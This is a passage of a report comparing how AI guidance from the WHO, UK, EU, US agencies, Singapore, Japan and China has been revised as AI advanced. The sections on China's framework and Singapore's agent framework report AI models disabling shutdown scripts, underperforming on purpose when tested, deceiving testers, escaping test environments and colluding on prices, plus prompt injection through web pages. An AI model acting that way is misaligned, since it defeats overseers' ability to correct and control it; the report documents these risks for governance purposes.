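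The WHO's 2024 AI guidance rests on six principles it set out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared: autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. The guidance applies these principles, unchanged, to several new uses, including patients asking a chatbot about their own symptoms. The WHO published a further edition in 2025.

The WHO warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine so much that one overlooks errors one would otherwise have caught. This warning may grow more important as models improve. A doctor who often sees a chatbot make mistakes stays alert, but may stop checking once mistakes become rare.

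### Schools

In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools, mainly for the companies that build and supply them. A product for pupils had to filter harmful content throughout a conversation, record what pupils typed, alert staff to possible danger, resist attempts to get around its safeguards, and protect personal data. The department was mostly worried about what a chatbot might show pupils or disclose about them.

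A year later, in January 2026, the department reissued the document as a set of standards and added four subjects: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Under the standards, a product should give hints and encourage pupils to attempt a problem before it gives a full answer. It should not present itself as a person, encourage pupils to become attached to it, flatter them, or use techniques that keep pupils talking for longer. If it recognises signs of distress, as it should be able to, it should direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding staff.

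The 2025 filters would have missed most of these harms, which come from a product working well, or at least as its designers intended. A pupil who confides in a friendly chatbot every evening may never see a harmful sentence, and a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay may write it well.

Events in 2025 probably prompted the additions. In April OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company, alleging that he had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it had encouraged his suicide. Language models could already hold a sympathetic conversation when the department wrote its first version, so the department was responding more to new evidence of harm than to a new ability.

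Schools have statutory duties to keep children safe, and the department's safeguarding guidance refers them to the standards, which are not law. A school that buys a product without these features could have trouble justifying the purchase to inspectors after an incident.

### Research and the living guideline

In March 2024, the European Commission, together with European countries and research organisations, published "living guidelines" on generative AI in research for researchers, their institutions and funders. Under the guidelines, researchers remain responsible for their results and should disclose substantial use of AI. They should also avoid substantial use of it in peer review, because pasting unpublished work into a chatbot could expose it.

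The term "living guideline" comes from medicine. The team behind one keeps searching for new studies, and when the evidence on a treatment shifts enough, it revises the recommendation on that treatment, leaves the others unchanged and issues a dated version. The WHO's living guideline on drugs for COVID-19 went through more than ten versions between 2020 and 2023 as trial results came out.

The Commission borrowed the format but did not have the same flow of evidence. It promised regular updates, invited comments from researchers, and published the second version in April 2025, after 13 months. That was quicker than most professional bodies but slow by medical standards, and in the meantime companies released the first widely used reasoning models. Medical teams know they need a new version when a trial ends, but AI in research seldom has an equivalent event, so someone has to decide that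 enough has changed.

Guidance described as "living" is not always revised quickly. The State Bar of California calls its guidance a "living document" in *Ethics & Technology Resources*, but the two versions are 30 months apart. Some proposals would write review dates or capability triggers into guidance, so that readers would at least know when to expect the next version.

### Who has to keep up

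Guidance that stays current usually leaves readers to check the facts that change. The ABA's Opinion 512, for example, tells lawyers to find out which products train on users' data instead of listing them. This keeps the opinion current, but a lawyer working alone may have neither the time nor the knowledge to read a supplier's terms properly. It also means that thousands of lawyers research the same few products.

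Guidance that its issuer plans to replace can include specific details, as the Bar Council's did when it named products and cited error rates. Readers then depend on the issuer to update it, and an outdated figure in official guidance can mislead them more than no figure at all.

Neither approach deals well with a harm that nobody has listed. Lawyers could extend the duty of confidentiality from paper files to chatbots fairly easily because they already knew what a leak was. But in January 2025, no existing duty required school suppliers to stop chatbots from flattering children. The department had to write that rule itself after the problem became public.

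## US federal guidance under two administrations

The timing of federal agencies' AI guidance depended much more on who was president than it did for courts and bar associations, which mostly chose for themselves when to revise theirs. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and federal bodies spent the next year writing the guidance it requested. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which told his advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

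### The budget office's 2024 memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues management rules that federal agencies have to follow, published a draft memo on AI two days after Biden's order. OMB received 208 written comments on the draft, according to its response to them, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It published the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

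OMB's memo covered only the risks that arise when an agency relies on AI output in its decisions or actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024). It required safeguards for two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone's civil rights, benefits, job or similar interests. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system.

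At the launch, Vice President Kamala Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital that wanted AI to help doctors diagnose patients. The hospital would first have to show that the system's diagnoses were not racially biased.

### What survived the change of president

Trump's January order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on 3 April 2025, ten days late. It told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to favour American products, but changed the safeguards less than the tone.

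| Safeguard | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category that triggers the rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" | Merged and renamed |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Mandatory | Mandatory | Kept |
| Independent review | A separate duty | Part of the impact assessment | Kept in another form |
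| Human review and appeal | Mandatory where practicable | Mandatory when appropriate | Kept |
| Discrimination | Assess effects on fairness between groups, reduce any discrimination, keep monitoring for it | Cover unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, and monitor for breaches of civil rights law | Narrowed |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | Users and the public, where appropriate | Narrowed |
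| Public notice of the system in plain language | Mandatory | No such duty | Dropped |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Mandatory | No such duty | Dropped |
| Choosing a human instead | Mandatory where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |

The remaining right of appeal is less useful without notice. A person who loses a benefit can still ask an official to review the decision, but may not know that software flagged the claim, and so would not ask whether the software was wrong. Agencies must still publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but few claimants are likely to consult it.

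OMB also exempted pilot projects from the safeguards if they were limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer had approved them. It did not define "limited". It extended the deadline for agencies to document that their high-impact systems complied from December 2024 to April 2026.

Even so, a striking amount carried over, given that the administration had revoked the order behind the first memo. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB kept the chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024, along with the governance boards and the inventories. This is partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo of this kind, so Trump could have it rewritten but could not simply abolish it. A separate statute requires the inventories. Trump had also signed an order on trustworthy federal AI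 in December 2020, which OMB cites repeatedly in M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to a decade of advocacy for such safeguards by civil society, industry and academics, which began well before either president's order.

Very little in the new memo responds to changes in AI itself. Some companies had begun to sell agents by April 2025, but OMB does not mention them. The memo still covers agents because it applies to fully autonomous systems and its definition of high-impact AI includes output that is a principal basis for "decisions or actions". Agencies must also reassess a system after a significant modification, which would include a supplier's update that makes earlier tests misleading. An agency whose software closed benefit claims on its own would therefore have to test it before use and again after such an update. OMB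 was less exact about stopping a system, asking for a suitable fail-safe "when practicable", whereas Australia's 2026 addendum on agents covers intervention and shutdown separately.

A companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, came out the same day. It replaced M-24-18, a Biden memo from October 2024, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. OMB wanted contracts that made it easy to change supplier and kept suppliers from training commercial products on government data without permission. The Biden administration had shared both concerns.

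### Which tools count as high-impact

The 2024 memo also used the phrase "principal basis", and since 2025 it has become the main way for agencies to avoid the safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies on using AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considered most such uses, including software that evaluates applicants, not to be high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been assuming the opposite.

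Their assumption was reasonable, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, and its memo states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. OPM argued more narrowly that if an official independently reviews the data behind a recommendation and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it, the official's own review justifies the decision, and the AI output is not its principal basis.

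Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. Software that summarises and recommends candidates will probably influence who gets the job, and under OPM's reading nobody has to test it beforehand or monitor it for bias. Other agencies had used similar reasoning in their AI inventories.

OPM's argument is sound when the official actually does the review. But an official with several hundred applications and a ranked list will be tempted to read only the top of the list, which would make the ranking the principal basis for the decision. The safeguards now depend on this human review, and staff cuts make such shortcuts more likely. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the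 AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### "Unbiased" AI and the rules of 2026

In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for large language models that agencies buy. The models should be "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which rules out building partisan judgments into their answers. On 11 December OMB turned these principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. The rules exempt some models, such as those a contractor uses only incidentally for administration, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

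In practice, the memo mostly requires suppliers to provide documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and where it fails, and to give users a way to report bad answers. An agency could use these documents to judge a model's accuracy whatever it thinks of the politics. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting suppliers evaluate their own products and for barely scrutinising existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for neutrality because there is no agreed test, so a supplier can choose questions on which its model looks balanced.

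Politics plainly prompted the memo. Language models had been answering questions on contested subjects since 2022, and OMB did not cite any new capability. But unlike M-25-21, the memo applies specifically to language models, so it at least addresses the technology that agencies were then buying in quantity.

OMB had not replaced any of these memos by the summer of 2026. The White House list of its memos ran to M-26-15, dated 24 June, and none of the 11 after M-26-04 has AI in its title. The new rules have come from individual agencies instead. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, wrote contract terms specifically for AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. It made some changes that industry groups had requested in a public consultation, as Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported. (The 2026 framework for early government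 access to new models is a separate arrangement with developers.)

### NIST's framework and profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical standards but cannot make companies follow them. Congress asked it for a voluntary framework on AI risk, and NIST published the first edition of the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. It had drafted nearly all of the framework before ChatGPT came out.

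The framework has four functions. An organisation first decides who is responsible for AI risk (govern), then works out what a system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests for those harms (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). These steps apply equally to a credit-scoring formula and a chatbot, so the framework remained valid when chatbots arrived. But it was not detailed enough for an organisation that had never used a language model, which would not know which harms to test for.

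Biden's order, summarised in Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), told NIST to fill this gap. NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions in response. The risks include "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination), leaks of personal data, help with making weapons, and people trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it. Although a president set the deadline, the profile is the clearest case of federal guidance being updated for a new kind of AI, because its content came from the technology.

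In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework covers these subjects only briefly, for example in a passage on diversity in the teams that manage AI risk. They are much more prominent in the profile, where three of the 12 risks are harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers false content. The plan names only the framework, so it is unclear how far NIST was supposed to edit the profile. If advances in technology had prompted the revision, it would probably have expanded the advice on false content, since image and video generators improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025.

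Over the following months NIST worked on new documents rather than a new edition of the framework. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for different kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together, and in December it released a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to secure agents. In February the center announced an initiative on standards for agents.

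Another NIST paper that February dealt with identity. If an agent logs in with an employee's account, the records attribute its actions to the employee, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them opened a file or sent a payment. The agent also gets all of the employee's permissions, including ones its task does not require. Giving each agent its own identity and limited permissions would help with both problems.

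This work did respond to changes in the technology, and it went ahead under the same administration that ordered the deletions. Work on security seems to have been easier to continue than work on fairness. NIST has also drafted guidance for developers on dangerous capabilities.

### Who invented it

US patent law allows only human beings to be inventors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2022, ruling against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named an AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. The decision did not settle how much a person must contribute when AI does some of the work, and Biden's order told the Patent Office to answer that question.

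In its guidance of 13 February 2024 on AI-assisted inventions, the US Patent and Trademark Office borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people invented something together. Each named person had to contribute significantly to the invention, and the contribution had to be substantial in relation to the whole. Explaining well-known ideas or the state of the art was not enough. At least one person had to pass this test for each claim in the patent.

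The office illustrated the test with two engineers designing a part for a remote-controlled car. They were not inventors if they asked an AI system for a design and simply adopted it, but they were if they altered the design significantly after their own experiments. Stating a general goal did not make someone an inventor, although a person who skilfully wrote a prompt to get a particular solution to a specific problem might qualify.

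On 28 November 2025 the office withdrew this guidance completely. It reasoned that the test for joint inventors applies only between people, and because AI cannot be a joint inventor, the test does not apply when one person works with AI. The ordinary test of conception applies instead, under which the person must have formed in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. It still uses the joint-inventor test when several people worked together.

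Political direction explains the change better than AI's growing ability to invent. The 2024 guidance came out of the order Trump had revoked, and the replacement removed a special hurdle for people who invent with AI. There is no sign that AI's growing ability played any part, since the office's argument was about how to read case law and would have applied equally to the software of 2010.

The comparison with equipment becomes harder to sustain as AI grows more capable. A microscope shows a chemist what is there, whereas an AI system may propose a complete new compound and explain why it should work. It is unclear whether a chemist who only recognises that the proposal is good has conceived the compound. In 2024 the patent office warned that recognising the value of AI output does not necessarily make someone an inventor, but it did not repeat the warning in its shorter 2025 text. On a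 strict reading, conception could be a harder test to pass than significant contribution, since the whole idea must form in a human mind. In practice applicants will probably find it easier, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors and examiners seldom question this. Inventorship is then likely to be disputed years later, when a competitor tries to invalidate a valuable patent.

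### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley.

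Trump justified the change by citing what AI can now do. The order describes the leading systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Officials attributed this change to progress in AI more directly than any other revision, but it changed no safeguards.

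The legal definition also stayed the same. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever a 2020 statute already counts as AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. This includes spam filters. In the industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Readers of new federal documents therefore have to work out whether the term refers to an ordinary fraud detector or to something that may not exist yet.

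Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella found that the State Department calls one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for models close to real superintelligence.

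Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. Only Congress can put that definition into statute. Doing so could change more than vocabulary, because federal research programmes and NIST's standards work depend on the existing definition. The new definition would not automatically apply to OMB's safeguards, because M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different law, the defence authorisation act for 2019.

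## National frameworks for companies in Singapore, Japan and China

Singapore, Japan and China write their main AI guidance for companies, and changes of leadership have influenced its revision much less than they did in Washington. All three governments number editions like software versions, so readers can easily tell which text is current and how many came before it. All the frameworks are voluntary.

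| Document | Editions |
|---|---|
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework | First edition, January 2019; second, January 2020 |
| Singapore: framework for generative AI | May 2024 |
| Singapore: framework for agentic AI | 1.0, 22 January 2026; 1.5, 20 May 2026 |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | 1.0, 19 April 2024; 1.01, 22 November 2024; 1.1, 28 March 2025; 1.2, 31 March 2026 |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | 1.0, 9 September 2024; 2.0, 15 September 2025; 3.0, 14 September 2026 |

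Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a framework changed. China's has gone up a whole number every September while keeping the same basic structure, and Japan's added coverage of AI agents in the update from 1.1 to 1.2.

### Singapore adds a framework for each kind of AI

Singapore's data protection regulator published its first framework when companies mostly used AI for predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. The regulator asked them to assign responsibility for AI within the firm, decide how closely people should be involved in each decision, manage their data and models, and communicate with customers. The level of human involvement depended on how likely a harmful mistake was and how serious it would be. The second edition kept this method and added examples from companies.

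A company that buys access to a language model cannot inspect its training data or repair its faults, so earlier advice on managing models was less useful for generative AI. In 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the technology industry, published a separate framework covering nine subjects, including incident reporting, independent testing and tracing AI-made content. Much of it was about what developers and governments should do.

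The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Singapore had also presented the 2019 and 2020 editions of its AI governance framework. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It builds on the 2020 framework, so a bank setting up an agent has to read both.

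IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts:

- Assess and bound the risks. A company decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits the agent's tools, data and accounts. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent may be free to investigate a software fault however it likes and still be unable to change a single file.
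- Make humans accountable. The company decides who answers for what, including its suppliers, and picks the points at which the agent must wait for approval, such as before an irreversible action.
- Use technical controls. Before launch, staff test whether the agent follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. They then release it gradually and keep monitoring it.
- Help users take responsibility. Users need to know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what remains their job.

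In the first part, companies still weigh likelihood against severity, as in the 2020 method, but they also consider new factors about an agent's actions, such as whether they can be undone. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but nobody can recall an email it has sent to a customer. IMDA also accepted that people cannot watch everything agents do, because continuous oversight "becomes impractical at scale", and proposed approval points instead.

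### What 60 companies changed in four months

IMDA asked for comments and case studies at the launch, and published version 1.5 less than four months later after hearing from more than 60 companies. The new version opens with a table of changes that is much fuller than a GOV.UK change note. The table lists additions and refinements but no deletions. IMDA updated the text again on 5 June without listing those changes separately.

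The largest addition to the risks concerns agents that work together. One of IMDA's examples is a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, built to protect revenue, blocks them. Each does its job correctly, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Pricing agents at rival firms might also monitor one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude, and neither firm can inspect the other's agent. IMDA noted that researchers are still studying how far such risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

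The advice on technical controls became more exact about where to put a limit. A company can write "never pay more than $500 without approval" in an agent's instructions, or it can set the payment system to reject larger sums. The instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even after a long task or when a malicious web page contains conflicting instructions, while the payment system enforces the limit whatever the model does. IMDA recommended limits enforced by the surrounding system where possible in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps. It warned that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions.

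Version 1.5 also adds advice that companies monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This helps companies test whether reviewers are really checking what they approve. A reviewer who approves 200 requests in a row at three seconds each is probably not reading them. A low override rate can also mean that the agent is good, but that makes it hard to explain short response times on complicated requests. Most of the guidance for officials, lawyers and judges tells people to check AI output without suggesting how to find out whether they do.

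Other additions cover changes to a system after launch, since a small edit to one component can have large effects elsewhere. They also cover the loss of staff skills. If agents take over entry-level work, a firm may have nobody who can do it by hand when the agents fail.

One case study shows how Dayos, an automation company, applied the advice to the agent it uses for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study does not include the agent's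 error rate.

The companies that contributed know where controls fail in practice, but they also have an interest in guidance that recommends what they already do. Google, Tencent and Workday, which supplied case studies, sell AI products. The law firm Rajah & Tann says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that it contributed some of the additions. IMDA credits companies and government agencies for its material, and its summary of the feedback does not mention consumers or workers, who are affected by the agents' mistakes.

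IMDA wrote version 1.0 in response to a new capability, but most of the changes in version 1.5 came from industry feedback. IMDA could revise the text quickly because it had started collecting feedback on the day it published version 1.0. Australia's addendum on agents followed in June.

### Japan revises at the end of the financial year

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, after a public consultation early that year. It merged three older sets of guidelines, all written before ChatGPT was released, and incorporated principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023.

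MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) explains the structure of the guidelines, which separates text that should last from text that will go out of date. The main part sets out the society Japan wants and the principles companies should follow to get there, and an appendix covers how to apply them. Minoda (2026), in *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business*, describes the appendix as a collection of practical examples, including ways to organise AI governance within a firm. Hamamoto, who writes for the consultancy TIMEWELL, counts 42 pages in the main text of version 1.2 and 185 in the appendices. Britain's Playbook and its accompanying articles have a similar split.

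The first revision, version 1.01, came seven months after the original. The next, version 1.1, followed on 28 March 2025, according to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). In version 1.1, the ministries sorted a loose list of AI risks into technical risks, such as poisoned training data, and social risks, such as false information. This made the list easier to extend because it was clearer where a new risk belonged.

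According to Hamamoto, version 1.2 of Japan's guidelines is the first to deal explicitly with AI agents and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Hamamoto calls these "regulatory targets", but that term is too strong because the guidelines are voluntary. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government under the law, but it has no fines, so the guidelines remain the main source of detailed advice.

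The guidelines divide responsibility in a way that does not suit agents well. The ministries sort companies into developers that build AI, providers that turn it into a product or service, and business users. Suppose a retailer buys a general-purpose agent and connects it to its stock database and its bank. The retailer looks like a business user, but it has chosen what the agent can access. Those choices matter most for safety and would normally fall to the provider. Singapore's IMDA addressed a related difficulty in version 1.5 by separating companies that supply a platform for agents from those that build a particular system on it.

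The timing of Japan's revisions is clearer than the reasons for them. Version 1.1 came out on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, the last day of Japan's financial year. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) calls version 1.2 the edition "for fiscal year 2025". Companies can plan around a predictable March edition, but a subject that isn't ready by one March may have to wait for the next, unless the ministries issue an extra edition as they did in November 2024.

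### China's September editions

China's framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes the country's cybersecurity standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides its work. TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement China issued in October 2023.

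TC260 has released each edition during the annual national cybersecurity week, so the timing of revisions depends on the calendar. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence over AI policy through a technically strong committee.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
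|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; risks in its use | The same, plus wider effects on society, such as on jobs | The same three |
| Grading risks by severity | No grading principles | Principles added | Principles kept, with more emphasis on matching measures to the grade |
| AI agents | No heading of their own | No heading of their own | Their own heading and a nine-page appendix |
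| Robots and other embodied AI | No heading of their own | No heading of their own | Their own heading |
| Loss of human control | A future possibility | A future possibility, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle on preventing it | Also a present fault of some models |

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2025 edition as keeping the old structure and adding detail to each section, mainly through finer risk categories and the new grading principles. Version 3.0 changed the list of risks more. In a 2026 China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law attributed this to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical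 world.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misread what the user wants or drift away from it while planning. Its tools may be compromised. Someone may also corrupt or steal what it has stored in memory. Singapore's IMDA describes agents in terms of much the same components, but it wrote for companies deciding whether to deploy an agent, while TC260 writes for developers, operators and users.

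TC260 also listed "certain countries" cutting off chips and software through export controls as a risk to computing supply chains. It criticized closed models, the kind that most leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms. But it also noted that people can strip the safeguards from open models, which are China's strength, and that developers cannot then repair every copy.

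### Loss of control, from possibility to reported fault

The passages on loss of control changed in every edition. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 edition added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might precede this, and included "trusted application, preventing loss of control" among the governing principles for the first time.

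In 2026 TC260 kept the long-term worry but also listed misbehaviour, alongside hallucination, among the safety flaws of existing models. A model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide what it can do, or refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which models told to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. A model can do this if it runs on the same computer as the script and has permission to change files. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment and entered real systems.

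TC260 probably added the last example late in the drafting. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the restrictions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The timetable fixed the date of version 3.0, and that summer's events seem to have supplied some of its content. But TC260 did not name the models or the sources of its reports in the box, so companies cannot look up how the failures happened or whether their own supplier's model was involved.

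This warning is much more useful to companies than the 2024 one about AI that might one day seek power, because they can act on it by keeping the shutdown mechanism where the agent has no access to it. The revised principle reflects the change by singling out agents whose behaviour gets out of control and calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends with the requirement that AI must always remain under human control, a phrase the Chinese government has used since its 2023 initiative and that President Xi Jinping repeated in Shanghai in July 2026.

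Version 3.0 also opens with a warning that AI is starting to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its development might exceed what people can foresee or control. TC260 asked only for attention and vigilance in response.

### From framework to standards and law

Wen described the framework as a benchmark that companies do not have to follow but that regulators may use to judge them. Some recommendations have also become binding. In 2024 TC260 called for rules on labelling AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued them in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. Both took effect that September, two weeks before version 2.0 came out.

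China began developing binding rules for agents before the framework had a section on them. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines saying that developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. In July the national standards authority approved a plan for a mandatory standard on the basic security of agent applications, according to the weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026), published by a national engineering centre for industrial control security. China has recommended and mandatory national standards, and companies must comply with the mandatory ones. The approval only starts the drafting, so companies can look to version 3.0 of the framework and its appendix on agents, published seven weeks later, for an indication of what the standard may require.

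Chinese rules also addressed emotional dependence on humanlike software before TC260 raised the risk for robots. Interim measures on services that imitate human interaction took effect in mid-July, according to an earlier issue of the bulletin. In September, TC260 listed emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of robots that care for people or keep them company.

Chinese companies help draft this guidance as well as comment on it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, credits version 3.0 to the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's own data centre, research institutes and businesses. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a related draft practice guide on the security of AI applications released for comment in January, lists Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and two of the largest state banks among the organisations that wrote it. Firms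 that help write a guide can prepare for the standard that may follow, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that see only the published draft.

Companies will find some of the advice hard to follow for now. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data centre, said China still lacked routine professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. China's economic planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law. Currently, companies face separate rules on labelling and humanlike services, and will face rules on agents once the standard is ready.

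## How far guidance lagged behind what AI could do

Singapore, Japan and China all added agents to their guidance for companies in 2026, although developers had been able to buy access to an agent that operates an ordinary computer since October 2024. A single figure for that delay would hide a good deal. An issuer can mention a technology long before telling anyone what to do about it, and can revise a document several times while leaving a wrong description of the technology in place. Three measures separate these problems:

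- Naming lag is the number of months from the public release of a capability until an issuer mentions it in a particular document.
- Rule lag is the number of months until the issuer gives that document's readers a usable rule for it.
- Error span is the number of months for which a false statement about AI's limits stays in force.

A rule is usable if readers can tell from it what to do in a situation they would recognise, and if someone else could later check whether they did it. Advice to "be aware" of a risk meets neither condition, but several rules in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* meet both. The guide says an agent should normally be able only to read and draft, and should gain the power to send or publish only for the step that needs it. Departments should keep the switch that disables an agent outside the agent, and log its actions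 somewhere it cannot alter them. When an agent's owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent.

Another Canadian rule is that departments should have agents treat outside text as data to analyse, never as instructions. This is harder to follow, because a department can't guarantee that hidden text will never mislead an agent, though it can limit what a misled agent is able to do.

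### Agents that operate a computer

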